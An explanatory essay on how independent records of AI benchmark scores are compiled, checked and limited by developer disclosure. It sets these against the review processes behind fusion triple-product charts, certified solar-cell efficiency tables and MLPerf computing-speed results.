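# Independent records of AI performance: how they are compiled, checked and limited by what developers disclose

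## What a performance record is and how scores get into it

A performance record is an up-to-date collection of test results for several developers' AI models, kept so that people can compare the results over time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish scores when they release a model, but each company focuses on its own products and chooses which tests to use. Several outside groups therefore keep their own records. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains a public database of scores on dozens of tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks that the systems fail half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Arena, long known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the votes of users who compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which.

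Outsiders rely heavily on these collections to judge how fast AI is advancing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to forecast AI that matches people across most mental work, describes how the groups behind such collections compile datasets and extrapolate trends from them. It recommends clearer disclosure rules and independent replication before governments act on the results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's chart, credits the chart with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development before the summer of 2026. It also cites a comparison with the Keeling Curve, the long-running measurements that showed carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere. The comparison is too favorable to the AI chart in one respect, because most leading AI models, unlike the atmosphere,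 have owners who decide when they can be measured.

### From a test to a point on a chart

A score starts with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One common benchmark, GPQA Diamond, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology. Epoch AI runs it with a harness, the software that gives the questions to a model and marks the answers. The harness gives the model no standing instructions, keeps the developer's default setting for randomness, prompts the model to reason before answering, and then searches the reply for the word "Answer" followed by a letter. A reply that lacks this scores zero. Even on a multiple-choice test, then, the score depends on the harness as well as the model. Yi-34B-Chat, for example, averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options, which Epoch AI attributes to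 poor formatting.

Other benchmarks also need a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it act in several steps. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether a model can repair real faults in published software, and a model with a better scaffold may repair more of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, therefore includes only results from one scaffold in its SWE-bench Verified chart. This is an admission rule, a condition that a result must meet to be included.

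The keeper of the record also has to name the model precisely. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o on different days, and Epoch AI treats them as different models. Once the runs are over, the keeper averages their scores and publishes an entry with the names of the system and the test, the score and the date. A good entry also includes who produced the score, where they published it and what settings they used. For scores from elsewhere, Epoch AI gives the source and a link. For many of its own runs, it provides a log of every exchange between harness and model.

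The last step is to chart the scores. Stanford HAI plots GPQA Diamond scores from Epoch AI's data, and its line reaches 93% in 2025, above the 81.2% that human experts scored. The chart shows the year and the percentage but leaves out the prompt and the number of runs, which are in the database.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the same source. World leaders commissioned this scientific assessment at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report takes scores on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and two mathematics benchmarks from Epoch AI. It also uses data from METR, a non-profit, on the length of software task that AI agents complete 80% of the time, which doubled about every seven months according to METR's 2025 figures. Based on this one non-profit's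 measurements, the report projects that AI systems would complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if the trend continued.

Stanford HAI draws on a wider range of outside sources. Its finding that the gap between American and Chinese models has nearly closed comes from Arena's ratings, which put the best American model 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. It uses Epoch AI's list of notable models to report who builds leading models, and warns that Epoch AI selects the models by hand and that the list is not a complete count.

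### Three routes into a record

The keeper of a performance record can run the test itself, copy the score from the benchmark's official leaderboard, or copy the score the developer reports. Epoch AI does all three for its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on 59 benchmarks into one number per model. It runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for the other 14.

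Running the test is the expensive way to get a score, because the record's keeper pays for every answer. Some tests cost so much that Epoch AI leaves them to others. The keeper also needs access to the model, so Epoch AI has no results of its own for systems that a company uses only internally, such as Google's PaLM, which it gives as an example. Readers must trust the keeper's competence, but they can check much of it because Epoch AI publishes task definitions for its main tests. However, copyright prevents the logs of one mathematics test from being published online, and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, outsiders can read the models' work on only ten public questions.

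Copying scores from a leaderboard costs little and lets a record include tests that its keeper could not afford to run, but the keeper knows less about how the scores were produced. Epoch AI acknowledges this about the results it copies, and it relies on the benchmark's creators to verify submissions. A leaderboard score may be third-party, meaning that someone other than the developer measured it, or first-party, meaning that the developer measured and submitted it. This distinction is easy to lose when the score is copied into another table.

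Copying a score from the developer takes almost no work. Epoch AI does it for a set of older benchmarks, to widen the range of difficulty that its index covers. The reader then has to trust the developer on nearly everything, including that it ran the test as described, used settings comparable to everyone else's, and would have published a worse score. Stanford HAI states that it "assumes that company-reported results are accurate". The same chapter reports cases in which models did worse in independent testing than their developers had claimed, so Stanford HAI seems to have adopted this assumption for convenience rather than established that it is true.

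Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might cherry-pick the figures they report. It responds that it also uses its own runs and independent leaderboards, whose results are published however they turn out. That is a good response for its own runs, but it holds for a leaderboard only if the leaderboard publishes every result, and researchers have questioned whether Chatbot Arena does.

### How large a difference has to be

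Suppose every score in a record is honest and every setting identical. Two models can still differ by luck. The questions on a test are a sample of all the questions its authors might have asked, and a model may answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked simply right or wrong, where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ the number of questions. For a model that scores 80% on a 198-question test,

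$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{198}} \approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the result is best read as "somewhere between 74% and 86%".

The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both. If each score has a standard error of 2.8 points and the tests were separate, the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{2.8^2 + 2.8^2}$, or about 4 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, roughly 8 points, so a five-point lead could well be luck.

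The keeper can do better by comparing the models question by question. Two models tend to find the same questions hard, and where both fail, the failure says nothing about which is stronger. Miller's formula for this paired comparison subtracts the overlap:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' marks. With $r = 0.5$, the 8 points shrink to about 5.6. Averaging over repeated runs helps further. On HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 points, and at 1 to 2 points with averaging. But a keeper can do none of this without the answers to individual questions, and a developer's announcement normally gives only the total.

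Error bars in a record can make a difference between scores look more certain than it is. Epoch AI's main chart draws bars of one standard error rather than 1.96, so the difference between two scores can be within the range of chance even when their bars don't overlap. The standard error formula also assumes that questions are independent. Where several questions concerned the same passage of text, Miller found true standard errors up to three times the simple estimate.

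The standard error also doesn't cover differences in settings. MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, has over 12,000 questions, so the standard error for a model scoring near 90% is only about a quarter of a point. But Stanford HAI reports that rewording the prompt changes scores by around 2 points, and the scores of the 15 best models on the test span only about 4 points.

That crowding near the top is called saturation, when the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. On GPQA Diamond, a model at 93% misses about 14 of the 198 questions, and a rival tested separately would have to score a little over 97% before luck became an unlikely explanation for the difference. That leaves almost no room to detect a better model. Record keepers respond by adding harder tests, so a long record has to join results from different benchmarks.

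Contamination, which is harder to see, occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers do not track or disclose it. Epoch AI makes visitors solve a puzzle before they can open its logs, to stop automated programs from collecting test material for training. Independent testing does not solve the problem, because a contaminated model will get the same inflated score whoever runs the test.

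### What the developer controls

The developer decides whether and when outsiders can use a model. It has the model first and picks the release date, so it can have its own scores ready before anyone else has run a test. It sets the prompt, the scaffold and the amount of computing per question for the scores it publishes. It also chooses which tests to report and whether to include poor results.

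Developers choose from a wide range of tests. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and found 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. None of the benchmarks covered safety or bias, but the study left out model cards, the longer technical documents where developers usually put safety results, so this finding applies to what companies advertise and not to everything they disclose.

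These figures show how much freedom a developer has in choosing tests, and how rarely a reader can compare two companies' announcements. They do not prove that anyone hid a bad score, since a company might use a test only once because the test is new or suits an unusual product.

Selective disclosure means publishing some results and withholding others depending on how they turned out. Re-running published tests can expose a false score, but not selective disclosure. If a company claims 90% on a test where its model gets 70%, anyone with access to the model and the original settings can run the test and find out. But if the company ran ten tests and published the three best results, a re-run will confirm all three, even though together they make the model look better than it is. Only a record that includes the other seven results can correct that impression.

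Two scores for the same model on the same benchmark, one first-party and one third-party, make a matched pair. For example, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Both used the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions cannot explain the gap. Epoch AI believes that different settings do, but adds that testers often don't report the prompt and temperature they used, which makes the exact cause difficult to trace. A reader who saw only the 65% would not know that another plausible setup gave a score ten points lower.

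How far to trust a record therefore depends partly on whether it reports a raw score, a ranking or an estimate from a statistical model. It also depends on who takes the measurement, whose harness and scaffold they use, who checks the result, and whether the checkers can see individual answers or only a total. Finally, it depends on what the developer can withhold, whether a model, a setting or a bad result.

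## How fusion, solar-cell and computing-speed records are reviewed

Fusion, solar-cell and AI computing-speed records each have their own review process. A fusion result normally has to appear in a scientific journal before it is added. A solar cell has to go to a test laboratory to be measured again. A company that wants its computers in the MLPerf speed record has to show its code to its competitors. These checks are stricter than copying a score from a developer's announcement, but they still depend on someone submitting a result.

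### Fusion: review by a journal

Fusion releases energy when light atomic nuclei merge. The fuel has to become a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons break away from the nuclei, and stay hot and dense long enough to release more energy than the experimenters put in. In 1955 J. D. Lawson calculated the temperature, density and time required. Researchers now often combine these into one number, the triple product $nT\tau_E$.

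Here $n$ is the density in fuel nuclei per cubic metre, and $T$ is the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius. The energy confinement time, $\tau_E$, is the time the plasma would take to lose all its heat at the current rate. It measures how well the machine insulates the plasma, not how long the plasma lasts.

The reason for multiplying these three comes from a simple energy balance. A cubic metre of plasma holds thermal energy $3nT$, so it loses $3nT/\tau_E$ every second. In the usual fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, fusion puts back $\tfrac{1}{4}n^2\langle\sigma v\rangle\varepsilon_\alpha$ per second, where $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ describes how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature and $\varepsilon_\alpha$ is the energy each reaction leaves in the plasma. The plasma keeps itself hot if the gain at least equals the loss.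 Rearranging that condition and multiplying both sides by $T$ gives

$$n\,T\,\tau_E \;\geq\; \frac{12\,T^2}{\langle\sigma v\rangle\,\varepsilon_\alpha}.$$

This version ignores the energy that the plasma radiates. Between roughly 10 and 20 keV, $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ grows about as fast as $T^2$, so the right-hand side hardly changes and the same target applies across that range. The target changes at much lower or higher temperatures.

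Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, collected these values for experiments going back to the 1950s. Both men then worked at ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency that funds energy research. The journal *Physics of Plasmas* published their compilation in 2022. They required values to come from the peer-reviewed literature "unless noted otherwise". Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, updated the record with results from eight groups, four of them private companies.

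The two authors ran no experiments. They took numbers from other people's papers and calculated the triple product by one set of methods, so that machines of very different kinds could go on the same chart. Their entry for ST40, a compact magnetic fusion machine built by the British company Tokamak Energy, shows how this works. The company's paper has a graph in which the plasma stores 35 kJ of energy at 56 milliseconds into the pulse. About 30% of that belongs to fast particles from the heating beams and does not count as heat in the plasma, which leaves 70%. The beams delivered 1.6 MW, of which up to 8% passed straight through, and an electric current in the plasma added another 0.5 MW. Dividing the heat by the heating power gives the confinement time:

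$$\tau_E = \frac{0.7 \times 35\ \text{kJ}}{0.92 \times 1.6\ \text{MW} + 0.5\ \text{MW}} \approx \frac{24.5\ \text{kJ}}{2\ \text{MW}} \approx 12\ \text{ms}.$$

The paper gives a density of $5.5 \times 10^{19}$ per cubic metre and a temperature of 9.6 keV, so

$$n\,T\,\tau_E = 5.5 \times 10^{19} \times 9.6 \times 0.012 \approx 6.3 \times 10^{18}\ \text{keV s/m}^3.$$

Tokamak Energy had reported the same figure. The match is good evidence that the company used the right definition and calculated correctly, but not that its instruments were accurate, because every number in the calculation came from the company's own paper. A thermometer that read 20% too high would have raised both results by the same amount.

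Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of a fusion concept sometimes overstate the triple product by using the pulse length instead of the confinement time, especially in unpublished material. For ST40, using the 56 milliseconds that the pulse had already lasted would have given about $3 \times 10^{19}$, nearly five times the correct value. A journal reviewer who knows the field should notice this error, but reviewers work from a manuscript and do not normally visit the machine to take their own readings.

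### Where the keepers had to judge

Most papers omit some of the information required for the record, so Wurzel and Hsu have to decide how to handle the gaps. The table compares the ST40 entry with entries for three other private companies in the 2025 update.

| Experiment | Density (per m³) | Temperature (keV) | Confinement time | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Source of the confinement time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
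| ST40, Tokamak Energy, 2022 | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 9.6 | 12 ms | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | Calculated from stored energy and heating power |
| FuZE, Zap Energy, 2022 | 4.9 × 10²³ | 2.4 | 1 µs | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | Assumed |
| C-2W, TAE Technologies, 2023 | 1.69 × 10¹⁹ | 1.0 | 2 ms | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | Read from the slope of a graph |
| PCS-16, General Fusion, 2018 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.63 | 0.12 ms | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | Company's figure for the ions |

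TAE's paper left out the density. Wurzel and Hsu got a range from Hiroshi Gota, the paper's lead author, in a private communication, and then converted an average over the plasma into an estimate for its centre. The density is therefore the only part of this entry that did not come through a journal. This matters little, because an earlier TAE experiment still holds the best triple product for that type of machine.

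The Zap Energy entry depends more on assumptions. The company reported the temperature and density of the electrons, and Wurzel and Hsu assume that the fuel nuclei had the same temperature and a matching density. They also assume a confinement time of one microsecond, about the time the plasma takes to flow along the device, on the theory that most of the heat leaves that way. They add that this theory "would benefit from further study". Because the triple product is proportional to the confinement time, the entry would fall by half if the real time were half a microsecond. Readers who see only the dot on the chart won't know this, but the text and tables explain the assumption, and the data and code are published, so anyone who disagrees can put in another value.

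The biggest exception to the peer-review rule concerns the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a US government laboratory that fires lasers at small capsules of fuel. In December 2022 one of its shots released 1.5 times as much fusion energy as the lasers had delivered. This ratio is called scientific gain, and no controlled fusion experiment had exceeded 1 before. By May 2025 the laboratory had announced eight shots with a gain above 1, the best reaching 4.13. Peer-reviewed journals had described only the first when Wurzel and Hsu wrote their update. The update plots all eight, taking the other seven from the laboratory's websites and an engineering magazine, so the highest gain on its chart is a figure announced by the laboratory that measured it.

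Including the seven shots was defensible. Without them, the best gain would have been listed as 1.5 when it was probably above 4, and the update tells readers which results still lacked a journal article. There is also some evidence that NIF's early figures are reliable. The original compilation took its figures for an August 2021 shot from a technical report, and when peer-reviewed articles appeared, the measurements for that shot and two earlier ones needed only minor changes. But three shots from one laboratory are limited evidence, and they don't show whether early figures from a company seeking investors would be as reliable.

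In the update, Wurzel and Hsu also rewrote an equation that two readers had pointed out was ambiguous, replaced years with exact dates where they could, and asked readers to send in the rest. A larger change affects how the laser experiments are plotted. In 2022 they had divided the measured burn time of most laser experiments by three, to make it comparable with an idealised theory. In 2025 they left the measurements alone and raised the ignition threshold by a factor of three instead. The distance between each experiment and the threshold stayed the same, but nearly all the laser points moved up the page, so laying the old chart over the new one would show a threefold improvement that never happened. The update still contains at least one error, since the text dates the best triple product of TFTR, an American machine, to 1996 and the table dates it to February 1995.

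By 2025 Hsu had moved from the government to Lowercarbon Capital, an investment firm, and Wurzel was at Fusion Energy Base, a website he had set up mainly to inform private investors. If Lowercarbon holds shares in a company on the chart, Hsu has a financial interest in the confinement time he and Wurzel assume for it. Journal review offers less protection than the open data do, because a reviewer can ask whether one microsecond is reasonable but not whether Hsu and Wurzel would have been as generous to another company.

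### When the number stops working

Wurzel and Hsu acknowledge a weakness in the triple product. Density and confinement time can substitute for each other, so a thinner plasma does just as well if it is better insulated. Temperature cannot substitute for either, so they want readers to look closely at it in any claim about a record. One shot of MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, had a triple product above $10^{21}$ and sits on the chart's line for a gain of 1. But that line assumes a temperature of about 20 keV, and the shot reached 2.6 keV, so its actual gain was far below 1.

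Above about 20 keV, the triple product can mislead in the other direction. TFTR still has the highest triple product of any tokamak, the most common kind of magnetic fusion machine, because its plasma was above 40 keV. But the European tokamak JET has the highest gain, 0.63 in 1997, and that shot does not appear on the chart of record triple products.

At NIF, the triple product stopped being a reliable measure of progress once the fuel ignited. A shot in August 2017 had a triple product of $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ and yielded about 53 kJ of fusion energy. The August 2021 shot had a slightly lower triple product, $1.6 \times 10^{22}$, but yielded 1.3 MJ, about 25 times as much. Ignited fuel blows itself apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time and lowers the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu therefore ended NIF's line on the old charts with the 2021 shot and started a new chart of scientific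 gain. Keepers of AI records similarly change measures when a benchmark saturates, although a saturated benchmark only stops showing progress, whereas the triple product would have shown NIF getting worse.

### Solar cells: a laboratory measures the device

Solar cells are small enough to post to a laboratory, so the keepers of solar records can require independent tests instead of relying on papers alone. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), publishes the *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart*, which shows the highest confirmed efficiencies for some 28 kinds of cell from 1976 to the present. NLR includes an efficiency only if an independent, recognised test laboratory has confirmed it under standard conditions. Its examples of such laboratories are its own test centre, AIST in Japan, Fraunhofer ISE in Germany and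 the European Commission's ESTI laboratory.

Efficiency is the share of the incoming light that a cell turns into electricity. The standard conditions fix the light at 1,000 watts per square metre with a defined mixture of colours, and the temperature at 25°C. The laboratory measures the voltage with no current flowing ($V_{OC}$), the current per unit of area with no voltage across the cell ($J_{SC}$), and the fill factor ($FF$), which relates the most power the cell can deliver to the product of the other two. Then

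$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{V_{OC} \times J_{SC} \times FF}{\text{light power per unit of area}}.$$

NREL's *Solar Cell Efficiency Table Guide*, which explains the data behind the chart, describes two columns for checking whether each entry's efficiency agrees with its other measurements. For example, an imaginary cell with 0.70 volts, 40 milliamps per square centimetre and a fill factor of 0.80 delivers 22.4 milliwatts per square centimetre. The light supplies 100 milliwatts per square centimetre, so the efficiency is 22.4%. Readers can repeat the check with a calculator.

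Area is easy to get wrong. If the imaginary cell covers one square centimetre and its maker divides the power by 0.95, the calculated efficiency rises from 22.4% to 23.6% without any change in the cell. Efficiencies on the chart must therefore be based on either the cell's total area or the area inside an aperture, a mask that limits where the light falls. With the most common kind of mask, the metal strips that carry the current away must lie inside the opening, so the maker can't exclude the area they shade. According to NREL, accredited centres typically measure area to within 0.5%.

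Test laboratories also make mistakes, so the major ones compare measurements every few years in exercises called round-robins. These show how far the laboratories disagree and let each one check its stated uncertainty. Sometimes a second laboratory remeasures a cell. NREL expects the two results to differ, but by no more than the stated uncertainties. Fusion researchers lack this check from a second laboratory, since only Tokamak Energy can run ST40.

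The journal *Progress in Photovoltaics* prints companion tables to the chart, usually in January and July, listing the best verified efficiencies. Nikos Kopidakis, NREL's contact for the chart's data, co-wrote version 55 of the tables with five others. The compilers accept only measurements from accredited centres, which they list in the tables. People agree on an entry mostly because they have already accepted the rules on light, temperature, area and which centres count. The compilers still use judgment for a separate table of "notable exceptions", where they include cells that do not qualify as records for their class but that they consider significant and timely.

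Some measurements on the chart, particularly early ones, never appeared in the journal's tables, and the spreadsheet marks them. A few of the references are no longer online. NREL has kept them as a clue to where the numbers came from and asks readers for better references.

In 2008 a new international standard changed the reference spectrum of sunlight, which shifted most efficiencies by about 1% of their value. The compilers recalculated or remeasured many of the old entries and kept the original figures in a separate column. For entries they did not update, NREL multiplied silicon efficiencies by 1.01 and cadmium telluride efficiencies by 1.02, and left cells with several light-absorbing layers unchanged. A silicon cell listed at 20% therefore became 20.2%. AI records are harder to update when a benchmark changes, because no fixed factor converts scores on the old questions into scores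 on the new ones. The compilers have to run the old models again, which is possible only if those models still exist.

Certification establishes the efficiency of one cell on one day in one laboratory. It does not show how the same company's other cells perform or whether the cell lasts, although a notes column may indicate that a cell could be unstable. The laboratories are also not complete outsiders, since NLR, AIST and Fraunhofer ISE appear both in the chart's list of organisations and among its examples of test laboratories. The spreadsheet names the group that made each cell and the centre that tested it, so a reader can see whether they were the same.

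### MLPerf: competitors inspect the code

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI computing systems. The training benchmarks measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality, and the inference benchmarks measure how quickly it processes inputs with a model that is already trained. MLCommons, an industry consortium, organises the tests, but companies run them on their own machines, so every MLPerf score starts out as a first-party score.

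A buyer could not easily check a computing-speed result, because the largest systems contain thousands of chips and the software matters as much as the hardware. MLCommons has results reviewed by people from rival companies, who are best able to find a mistake or a trick. Under its rules as of May 2024, the process takes about four weeks from submission to publication.

A company has to register at least eight weeks before the deadline. By the deadline, it submits its results, code, run scripts, logs and a system description in encrypted form, so that nobody can see a rival's numbers and then improve their own. In the closed division, where everyone has to use the same model, the company must show in its code how it prepared the data and what it changed. It also runs compliance tests. Half an hour after the deadline, every submitter gets a summary of all the results.

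Companies raise objections in the first week of review. Each company must review at least one other, and MLCommons pairs companies that submitted similar numbers of results, so the biggest submitters review each other's work. Any submitter may inspect everything. Companies that object must identify the offending lines of code and the rule they break. In the second week, the company under challenge responds, and a committee of submitters and MLCommons officials tries to reach what the rules call "grudging consensus". If the committee can't agree, each submitting company gets one vote. Officials who submitted nothing can break a tie. If none of them is able and willing, the tie is settled with a random number generator.

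Companies can vote on objections to their own entries. MLCommons defends this by saying that every participant has a conflict of interest, so it lets the conflicts offset each other instead of trying to remove them. This works well against a trick that only one company uses, because all the others lose by it, but it should work less well when most companies use the same trick, since none of those companies would gain from an objection.

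If the committee upholds an objection, the company has until the third week to fix its code. The committee may allow a fault that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't change the ranking, but it expects the company to fix it next time. The submitters can also vote by a two-thirds majority to throw out an entry they consider deceptive.

Some systems also get an audit. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes the process for the inference benchmarks. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement and gets remote access to the machine, or watches over a shared screen while the company types the commands. The audit takes at least four hours and sometimes several days. The auditor compares the hardware and software with the submitted description and chooses some of the tests to rerun. The new speed should be within 2% of the original.

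A rerun would not expose software that had stored the answers beforehand, so Jiang suggests that the auditor ask the company to damage the model slightly, for instance by removing a layer. A system that does the calculation will then give bad answers at about the same speed. If the answers stay good, they are coming from somewhere other than the model. The auditor can also ask for evidence that the software speeds up models in general, not just those in the benchmark. Few AI capability records are checked this thoroughly, although recalled answers are a serious problem for them too.

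### What happens to a bad result after publication

MLCommons publishes all the results of a round at the same time, along with the code. After that, any member can challenge an entry by email. At least four MLPerf officials screen the challenge. If they take it up, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a short confidential report that includes the company's reply. The rules are more lenient for published results than for results under review. They cover only violations that, once fixed, would lower an entry's performance by more than 5%, so a company could lose its place over a 4% difference found during review but keep it if the same difference were found after publication.

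Training times depend heavily on chance, which partly justifies the higher threshold for the training benchmarks. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, each company runs a training test several times, drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the others. The averages still vary by roughly 2.5% either way for image tests and 5% for the rest. An error of 4% would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance using the times alone. But a reviewer who finds the error in the code doesn't need to infer it from the times.

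Some errors get through review. MLCommons says it sometimes modifies or invalidates published results, and it keeps a public log of the changes. SPEC, which runs another family of computing benchmarks, has a written procedure for handling rule violations in published results. Shared archives of AI results also have to decide how to handle them. Corrections made before publication are much harder to trace, because the committee's discussions, votes and decisions on particular entries are confidential and MLCommons deletes the private store of submissions after the next round. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many results needed correction before publication, how often companies make mistakes or how many errors their rivals miss.

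MLCommons also controls what companies may call their scores, because it owns the MLPerf trademark. Anyone can run an MLPerf benchmark and publish the result without review, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require the word "unverified" next to the score. A company that breaks the guidelines must take the material down within three working days. If it continues to break them, MLCommons can bar it from future rounds or permanently mark its results as non-compliant. As a result, advertisements and news reports show whether an MLPerf score was reviewed, which they seldom do for the scores in an AI company's launch announcement.

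### Results that nobody submits

How much a missing result matters depends on what people want to learn from the record. The solar chart shows the best result any cell has achieved so far. If a company makes a thousand cells and submits only the best, the chart is still correct, because the other 999 don't change the maximum. If the company withholds a better cell, the chart understates progress. Unreported results could make the chart overstate progress only slightly, if a company had the same cell measured at three laboratories and reported only the highest figure, which would benefit a little from measurement error.

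The fusion record also collects the best values, but people use it to compare companies, which makes a gap harder to interpret. Under the peer-review rule, a company that publishes nothing normally has no experimental point on the chart, whether its machine is poor or is very good and being kept secret. Some points arrive years late. General Fusion carried out the compression experiment in the table in 2018, but the journal article that brought it into the record is dated 2024. The plasma became much denser but hardly any hotter, and the company deserves credit for publishing a partly disappointing result. Although the chart usually leaves out finished experiments that have no paper, it includes a machine that had yet to run. Wurzel and Hsu plot SPARC, from the private company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, at its projected performance with a date of 2027, and they label the point as a projection.

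Companies choose whether to enter MLPerf and which benchmarks to run, and many stay away. HPCwire noted the absences in the headline of a 2022 article, *Nvidia Dominates MLPerf Inference, Qualcomm also Shines, Where’s Everybody Else?* A chip maker might stay out because its chips are slow, because it lacks the engineers to prepare an entry, or because its customers don't care about the benchmark. MLCommons has tried to make entry easier. HPCwire reported a rule change that let nearly every inference test finish in under ten minutes, though shorter tests don't give companies a reason to enter if they expect to lose.

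Companies that enter can still withdraw. In the example schedule in MLCommons' rules, submitters see one another's results on the Friday of the deadline and can withdraw until a Wednesday 19 days later. A company can therefore compare its results with its rivals' in private and then remove any that look bad. The rules do not require it to give a reason, and because the review is confidential, the public sees only the entries that remain. Inspecting the code of those entries does not correct this selective disclosure.

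One MLPerf rule does penalize companies for failing to report a result. A company may enter a system that customers cannot buy yet, in a category called "preview", if it promises to enter the finished product in a later round, normally the next one. The finished system must perform at least as well, allowing for chance. If the company does not submit it, or it turns out slower, MLCommons marks the earlier result as invalid. The rule works because the company already has a published result to lose, so it does not affect companies that never entered.

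## Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub: scores an outside group measures itself

Epoch AI (2024) launched its Benchmarking Hub, a database of scores, because people relied so heavily on companies' claims about their own models. Epoch AI tests models without waiting for developers to submit them, whereas MLPerf has results only for companies that enter. A company that sells its model to the public therefore cannot easily keep a bad score out of the Hub.

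### Choosing and running the tests

The Hub started with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of the hardest problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Epoch AI picked them because they were convenient to run, researchers already used them and the best models still had room to improve on them. Models soon neared the top score on MATH Level 5, so Epoch AI added harder tests, including SWE-bench Verified and its own FrontierMath. FrontierMath has several hundred problems, nearly all unpublished, and a typical one would take a specialist hours. The hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch AI copies scores for other tests, it prefers tests that resemble economically valuable work.

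Epoch AI gives priority to the newest models from the leading companies. It also looks for the best models that anyone can download, models from outside the United States and models whose training computation it can estimate, so that users can study how scores vary with availability, country and computation. Many weaker models are missing, mostly because Epoch AI never tested them rather than because it withheld low scores. Leaving weaker models untested does little harm to a record of the best AI.

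Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and eight times on MATH Level 5. Repetition removes only part of the luck in a score. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)},$$

where $V_{\text{questions}}$ measures how much the model's success rate varies from one question to another, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ how much its marks on the same question vary from run to run. For a model that scores 80%, the two add up to $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. If they are equal, 16 runs of GPQA Diamond reduce the standard error from the 2.8 points calculated earlier to 2.1, and even a thousand would leave it at about 2.0. To do much better, Epoch AI would need more questions.

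Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes an overhaul that made the results easier to check. Epoch AI began keeping question-by-question logs using Inspect, free testing software from the UK government. Its system also records the exact version of the code used for each run, but the public copy of the code may differ slightly. Epoch AI said in February 2025 that it would soon publish the exact versions, but its FAQ still describes this as a plan. The downloadable data keeps Epoch AI's own results and outside results in separate tables, so users can exclude the latter.

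Epoch AI can't test internal systems at all, and it has trouble testing models that lack an API, the connection through which software can send questions automatically. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of several such models, staff entered the problems in the models' web apps and graded the answers by hand. The apps could search the web, which Epoch AI's usual setup for this test doesn't allow. When one of the models, GPT-5 Pro, got an API, Epoch AI tested it again in the usual way. It solved six of the 48 problems each time, and eight different problems across the two runs.

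### Why one model gets different scores

Epoch AI has also studied how much a score depends on things other than the model. The study appeared in its Gradient Updates newsletter, which carries the opinions of individual writers, not the institute. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies that run models, paid for the experiments on its platform.

The study first looked at prompts and temperature. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It gives each candidate token $i$ a number $z_i$, and the software picks one at random with probability

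$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If there are only two candidates and the first has a number 1 higher than the second, the software picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero it always picks the first. A different token early in a long piece of reasoning can lead to a different answer. The wording of the prompt matters because it changes the numbers themselves.

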